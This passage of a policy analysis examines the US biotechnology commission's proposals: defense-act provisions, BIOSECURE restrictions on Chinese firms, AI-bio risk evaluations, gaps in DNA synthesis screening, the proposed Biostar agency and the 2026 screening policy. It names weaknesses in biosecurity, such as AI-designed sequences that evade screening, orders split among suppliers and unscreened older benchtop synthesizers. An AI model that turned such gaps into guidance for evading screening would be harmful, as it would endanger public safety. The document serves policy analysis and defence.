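Some of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. In-Q-Tel, Rozo's listed employer, invests in the field, and the commission has proposed a government-backed fund, run by a nongovernmental manager, that would do similar work. Kelly, whose company Ginkgo Bioworks sells laboratory work, told ChinaTalk that the government should help create large public datasets of the kind such laboratories produce. Both know the industry well and may be right, but neither is a neutral judge of how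 much public money it needs.

### The remedies and where they stand

Congress has mostly acted on the commission's proposals through the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy and nearly always passes. By January 1, 2026, two weeks after the president signed the fiscal year 2026 act, 21 of the 26 provisions NSCEB had counted in August had become law, by its own count. The act also requires the Pentagon to propose improvements to its biotechnology strategy, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

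This route suits military measures better than the rest of the plan. Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the commission, said in Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) that much work remained on matters that belong to other committees.

To address the silos, the commission proposes a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, led by a director whom the president appoints. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act would create the office, but Congress has not passed the bill. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it among the amendments House members submitted to the next defense act, which does not mean the House adopted it. Young was still asking for a White House biotechnology leader in September, as Maddox (2026) reported in *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in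 the White House*.

In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the versions of that act passed by the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee. In early December, Congress was still weighing what to include, according to *The Washington Sun*.

The commission's minimum is $15 billion over five years, an average of $3 billion a year. Congress has considered individual programs instead of the total. For example, NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* lists $10 million for pilot projects at the Food and Drug Administration's drug center. It would be hard to tell whether the country had reached $15 billion, because the government has no clear total of its biotechnology spending. House appropriators have asked the White House budget office to compile one.

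**Limits on Chinese access.** In 2024, Rozo told the hearing that the commission had no position on restricting genetic data, but by 2025 it had one. NSCEB's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* asked Congress to oversee two existing measures, a 2024 executive order on bulk sensitive data and a law on data brokers, and to add new powers if those measures prove too weak.

Congress has gone further on suppliers with the BIOSECURE Act, part of the December 2025 defense act, which restricts federal purchases from "biotechnology companies of concern" and grants to them. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* explains that the law names no companies but covers any on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list included BGI and WuXi AppTec by June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Department of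 Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026).

The bans are not yet in force. The White House budget office has until December 18, 2026, to publish its own list, and regulators must then revise the purchasing rules. The bans start 60 days later, probably in 2027, and existing contracts get five more years, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update 1260H List Released* (2026). Jeremy Levin, a prominent figure in the US industry, said that leaving the list to officials invites broader restrictions that can keep changing (European Biotechnology, *Trump administration tables new version of BIOSECURE Act*).

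In October 2026, the administration also banned imports from three BGI companies over ties to forced labor (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026). That month, the Treasury proposed restricting American investment in Chinese biotechnology, as the commission had recommended. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reported that the proposal would not restrict licensing deals. American companies could therefore keep buying the rights to the Chinese drugs behind Rozo's "DeepSeek moment".

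The commission wants the United States to work with allies, with the State Department using an existing technology fund for joint research and secure supply chains. This follows from Rozo's premise about data, since allies could contribute genetic diversity that the United States lacks. Cooperation would also make restrictions more effective. Luong warned at the 2024 hearing that American limits on investment are weaker if investors from other countries can step in. Rozo discussed one such ally, South Korea, in a 2025 book chapter.

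Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on biotechnology diplomacy in July 2026. In October, Representative Sheri Biggs introduced the Biotech Defense Act, which would make coordination with allies part of a Pentagon strategy (Bergeson, 2026, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*). None of the three bills had become law by early December.

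## The risk of misuse and the oversight Rozo proposes

The tools that help a company design a better drug could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. In the third of their white papers, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), the commission's staff advised policymakers to judge this risk by the type of AI tool, the user's skill in the laboratory, and the user's intent. A table in the paper, simplified here, combines the first two:

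| User | Risk from an LLM | Risk from a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Could wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern, because amateurs probably couldn't use the tool |
| Expert | None of concern | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection |

The staff admitted that intent is hard to determine. They also warned that a well-meaning researcher could accidentally cause harm if a model trained on incomplete data gave a wrong answer.

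In January 2024, the staff concluded that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon. They reasoned that a chatbot only repeated what was already on the internet and could not teach the hands-on skills needed to alter a virus. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a novice with access to public information may still not know which parts matter or why an experiment failed, and the staff listed troubleshooting among the things chatbots could help with. They acknowledged that few studies had measured the risk.

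### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The finding is now out of date, at least as a description of what models know. In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology questions. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% right, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the best models gave better advice than PhD-level experts on troubleshooting lab experiments.

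AI companies have become more cautious too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

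The evidence from lab work is less alarming. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology-related tasks, some with LLMs and some with only the internet. About 5% of the LLM group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, not a meaningful difference. The LLM group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished the core series that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier in 2025.

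Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that trial. Experts at a June 2025 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), agreed that testing generally lags behind the models. One participant said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The participants, who included officials from Rozo's commission, warned against assuming that a model's impressive answer will work in the lab or that today's obstacles will last.

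The staff's distinction between LLMs and design tools has only partly held up. Policy analysts still find it useful. For example, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models and biological AI tools separately. But the staff's reason for not worrying about amateurs using design tools no longer holds, because an AI agent can now write the code and run the tool for them.

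The staff had considered this combination and called it "still far from a reality", although they noted that one company already had a chatbot that controlled a set of design tools. Two years later, GPT-5 was designing reactions for Ginkgo's robots to run. Participants at the roundtable recommended testing whole systems of connected tools, because testing each model separately can miss what the models do together.

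### The gaps Rozo sees in synthesis screening

Rozo spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on April 30, 2025. According to the automated transcript, *Building Resilience* (2025), she said biotechnology can be used "for immense good, but also for immense harm". She wants the United States to stay in the lead partly so that it can put its values and a commitment to safety at the forefront.

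Her main example was synthesis screening. Gene synthesis turns a design into a physical thing, and she argued that this makes it a good place for a safeguard, because "the design by itself can't cause harm". The argument has become stronger as AI has improved, because if a model can give a novice expert advice, preventing misuse depends more on checks on materials.

At the time, no law required DNA companies to screen their orders. Instead, the government used its research funding. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency, researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed its rules. Rozo called this a great step forward, then listed what was missing:

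- **No agency in charge.** She named the health, commerce, justice and homeland security departments, the FBI and parts of the White House. None had screening as its main job.
- **Reliance on known threats.** Companies check orders against sequences that are known to be harmful. AI can help design sequences that work in a similar way but look different, so screening may miss them. The framework called for screening to cover such sequences eventually, but Rozo said "we don't really know how to do that yet".
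- **No way to test the system.** The government could not tell whether screening worked.
- **Unclear liability.** Nobody had settled who would be responsible if something went wrong.

She added that every advance in technology would require another policy or law. The same gaps would then appear for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. She concluded that the government could not keep solving these problems one at a time.

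NSCEB adopted a similar position. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, a section of its final report, the commission wrote that officials took 13 years to update their guidance on gene synthesis screening. It also found that many of the agencies involved see biosafety and biosecurity as peripheral to their missions.

### Biostar

Rozo proposes combining the government's existing powers over biosafety and biosecurity in one body, which she called Biostar "for the purposes of today's discussion". It would have $1 billion over five years, and would fund research, find weaknesses, and regularly update the rules with industry.

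Rozo then went back through her list, describing how each item would work if Biostar existed. Biostar would be the agency in charge, and its research arm would work on predicting what a DNA sequence does, so that companies could recognize a dangerous design they had never seen before. She argued that the government has to pay for this research because no company has an incentive to solve the problem alone. Attal-Juncqua, the moderator, said suppliers already receive many orders for sequences whose function they don't know.

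Biostar would test the system by sending companies controlled orders for harmful sequences and seeing how far each one got. The tests would take place in a "sandbox", a protected setting in which Biostar carried the liability. Companies and laboratories could report problems without punishment, as pilots can. After an accident, an independent board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board would investigate, and Biostar would use its findings to revise the rules.

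This covers most of her list but leaves liability largely unresolved. The sandbox only establishes who is responsible during a test, and investigators can explain an accident without deciding who pays for the damage.

The commission's proposed body would combine roles that aviation keeps separate. It would enforce screening, license high-containment laboratories and collect the no-fault reports itself, so a company might hesitate to report a mistake to it for fear of punishment. Pilots send their no-fault reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and aviation's safety board is independent of the regulator.

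The commission's written recommendation is softer than Rozo's presentation. In it, the commission asks Congress to direct the executive branch to advance safe and responsible biotechnology, and describes a new entity as "one solution". The entity would have five responsibilities, which cover Rozo's three functions and add promoting best practices and working with other countries.

Both versions put the new body in the Commerce Department. The commission chose Commerce for its culture of promoting innovation, its focus on security, and its experience with standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The transcript attributes this answer to the moderator, but the speaker says "we recommend" on the commission's behalf, so it is almost certainly Rozo's.

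Commerce's role in promoting innovation is also the main objection to putting the entity there. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), which the commission cites in support of a new entity, called for an agency separate from any department that "funds, conducts, or promotes life sciences research". Biosecurity could also become peripheral at Commerce, which exists to help American business. Rozo was open to negotiating the location and said the commission looked forward to working with Congress on it.

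A year before Rozo proposed Biostar, NSCEB's staff suggested in their fourth white paper that an independent group, overseen by NIST, assess the risks of AI models. They also considered guidance on publishing potentially harmful code and a yearly intelligence assessment of AIxBio threats. Rozo's plan concentrates instead on biology laboratories, DNA suppliers and the rules they follow. She said Biostar could also help measure what AI systems can do and test them securely with the national laboratories, but this would be a research program, and developers would not have to submit their models.

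### From Biostar to the 2026 screening policy

Congress has not created Biostar. The closest measure is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to issue screening rules within a year for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. It also includes a way to detect customers who split a suspicious order among several suppliers.

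The bill borrows several of Rozo's ideas, including the sandbox, but not the new body. Instead, the White House science office would study how to consolidate biosecurity powers and whether that requires a new entity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* calls this the first legislative step toward the commission's recommendation. It is a small step, because the bill requires a plan that may not include a new agency and authorizes no money for one.

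The executive branch has moved further on screening, though slowly. On May 5, 2025, five days after Rozo spoke at Brookings, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The new framework takes full effect in October 2027.

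Under the new policy, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software NIST has verified. Suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in a researcher's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

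The bill and the policy fill Rozo's gaps to different degrees:

| Gap | Biostar, as Rozo described it | Senate bill | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | One body for biosafety and biosecurity | Commerce writes the screening rules; NIST develops standards | NIST sets standards and verifies screeners |
| Unfamiliar sequences | Research on predicting what a sequence does | NIST research on the same problem | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern |
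| Testing | Controlled orders to suppliers | Adversarial tests at random intervals | NIST tests screeners and suppliers |
| When something goes wrong | Independent investigation | Damages of up to $750,000 for breaking the rules | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
| Keeping up to date | Regular updates with industry | At least every two years | Review at least every four years |

The policy therefore does much of what Rozo wanted for synthesis screening without a new agency. This weakens the case that screening needs Biostar, but the policy does not address her other examples, such as mirror life.

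Its main weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but raised this problem, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. He hopes that suppliers will choose to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, leaving those already in laboratories open to misuse, and that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

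NIST's budget is another concern. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but said NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money it needs. Rozo asked for new powers and the funding to use them, but so far the government has mainly provided the powers.

Only Congress can require every supplier to screen. The Senate bill has a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, but neither had passed by mid-November. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, after the commission's authority has expired. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed such a law, and researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

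### What four biosecurity organizations wanted

In April 2024, a year before its final report, the commission received detailed comments from four organizations: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biological program and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) supported many of the staff's ideas but thought the oversight was too weak.

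The groups mainly asked for mandatory safety evaluations of highly capable AI models before release. Developers would have to check whether a model could help someone revive a virus that no longer circulates or create a new one able to start a pandemic. A federal agency would audit the results. The groups valued synthesis screening, but they did not want it to be the first line of defense, because a dangerous design already exists by the time screening happens.

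They also asked for:

- mandatory screening of all DNA orders and customers, including those without federal funding
- security rules for cloud labs, such as checks on users and samples, before the government builds a national network
- limits on access to the riskiest biological design tools, many of which academics share openly
- review of potentially harmful algorithms before the work begins, because by the time of publication many people already have the information

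The final report met much of the request on screening. Its proposed entity would enforce screening procedures, and the commission criticized existing rules for being voluntary and limited to federal research. The report fell well short of the request on AI models. The commission's biosafety recommendation includes research on using machine learning to assess unfamiliar sequences, but it does not require developers to evaluate their models or give any agency the power to audit them.

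This is the most important gap in the plan because general models have become much more capable. Screening can stop a dangerous order, but it cannot stop a model from helping someone who already has the materials. The commission may have thought AI regulation belonged elsewhere, as lawmakers were still debating AI safety in general. But a body created to find emerging biological risks will struggle to do so without the right to examine the models.

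The organizations have nevertheless supported much of what followed. NTI (2025) agreed with the commission that the new entity should be a key part of government investment in the bioeconomy, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the Senate bill. Attal-Juncqua, who co-wrote the 2024 response with three others, moderated Rozo's Brookings conversation a year later. She asked about research cuts, legal powers and international partners, but did not ask why the commission had left out mandatory AI evaluations.

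### Racing and caution

The commission argues that good oversight helps the United States compete. It objects to moratoria, which halt research when the rules fall behind, writing that innovators who have to stop unexpectedly "lose time, money, and public trust". Rozo similarly said that Biostar could turn a "compliance burden into an economic driver".

This is plausible for synthesis companies. A responsible supplier pays for screening and a careless competitor doesn't, so a rule for the whole market would remove the competitor's cost advantage. Such a rule could also work across borders. The Senate bill would cover foreign suppliers that sell to American customers, and Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such conditions on access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

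But some safety measures slow research. If a test shows that an AI model or an experiment is too dangerous, someone has to delay or stop it, even if a Chinese laboratory carries on. The commission's staff had proposed comparing the United States with its rivals partly so that the country would not lose "any competitive advantage" through oversight. Hopkins and colleagues objected that competition should not be the main basis for such rules, and that protecting the public should come first. Rozo has not said which should take priority when the two conflict.

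She does not think the race rules out cooperation. At Brookings, she said that work with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity "should include China", apparently adding "where prudent", though the transcript is garbled at that point. She reasoned that "biology doesn't respect borders", so American rules would not be enough if other countries did not follow them. She wants Biostar to promote safety standards through technical bodies and the United Nations, including among countries that do not share American values.

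This is partly compatible with restrictions on Chinese companies. The two countries could agree on how to screen DNA orders without sharing genetic data or manufacturing technology. Sharing information about accidents or newly discovered weaknesses would be harder, because each side might suspect the other of hiding a weapons program or looking for ideas. Rozo named no Chinese partner and no specific agreement to pursue.

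Her point about borders also weakens her claim that American leadership makes biotechnology safer. A country can lead in a technology and still be slow to write rules for it. The United States spent 18 months replacing its screening framework, while Britain, the European Union and New Zealand worked on their own measures.
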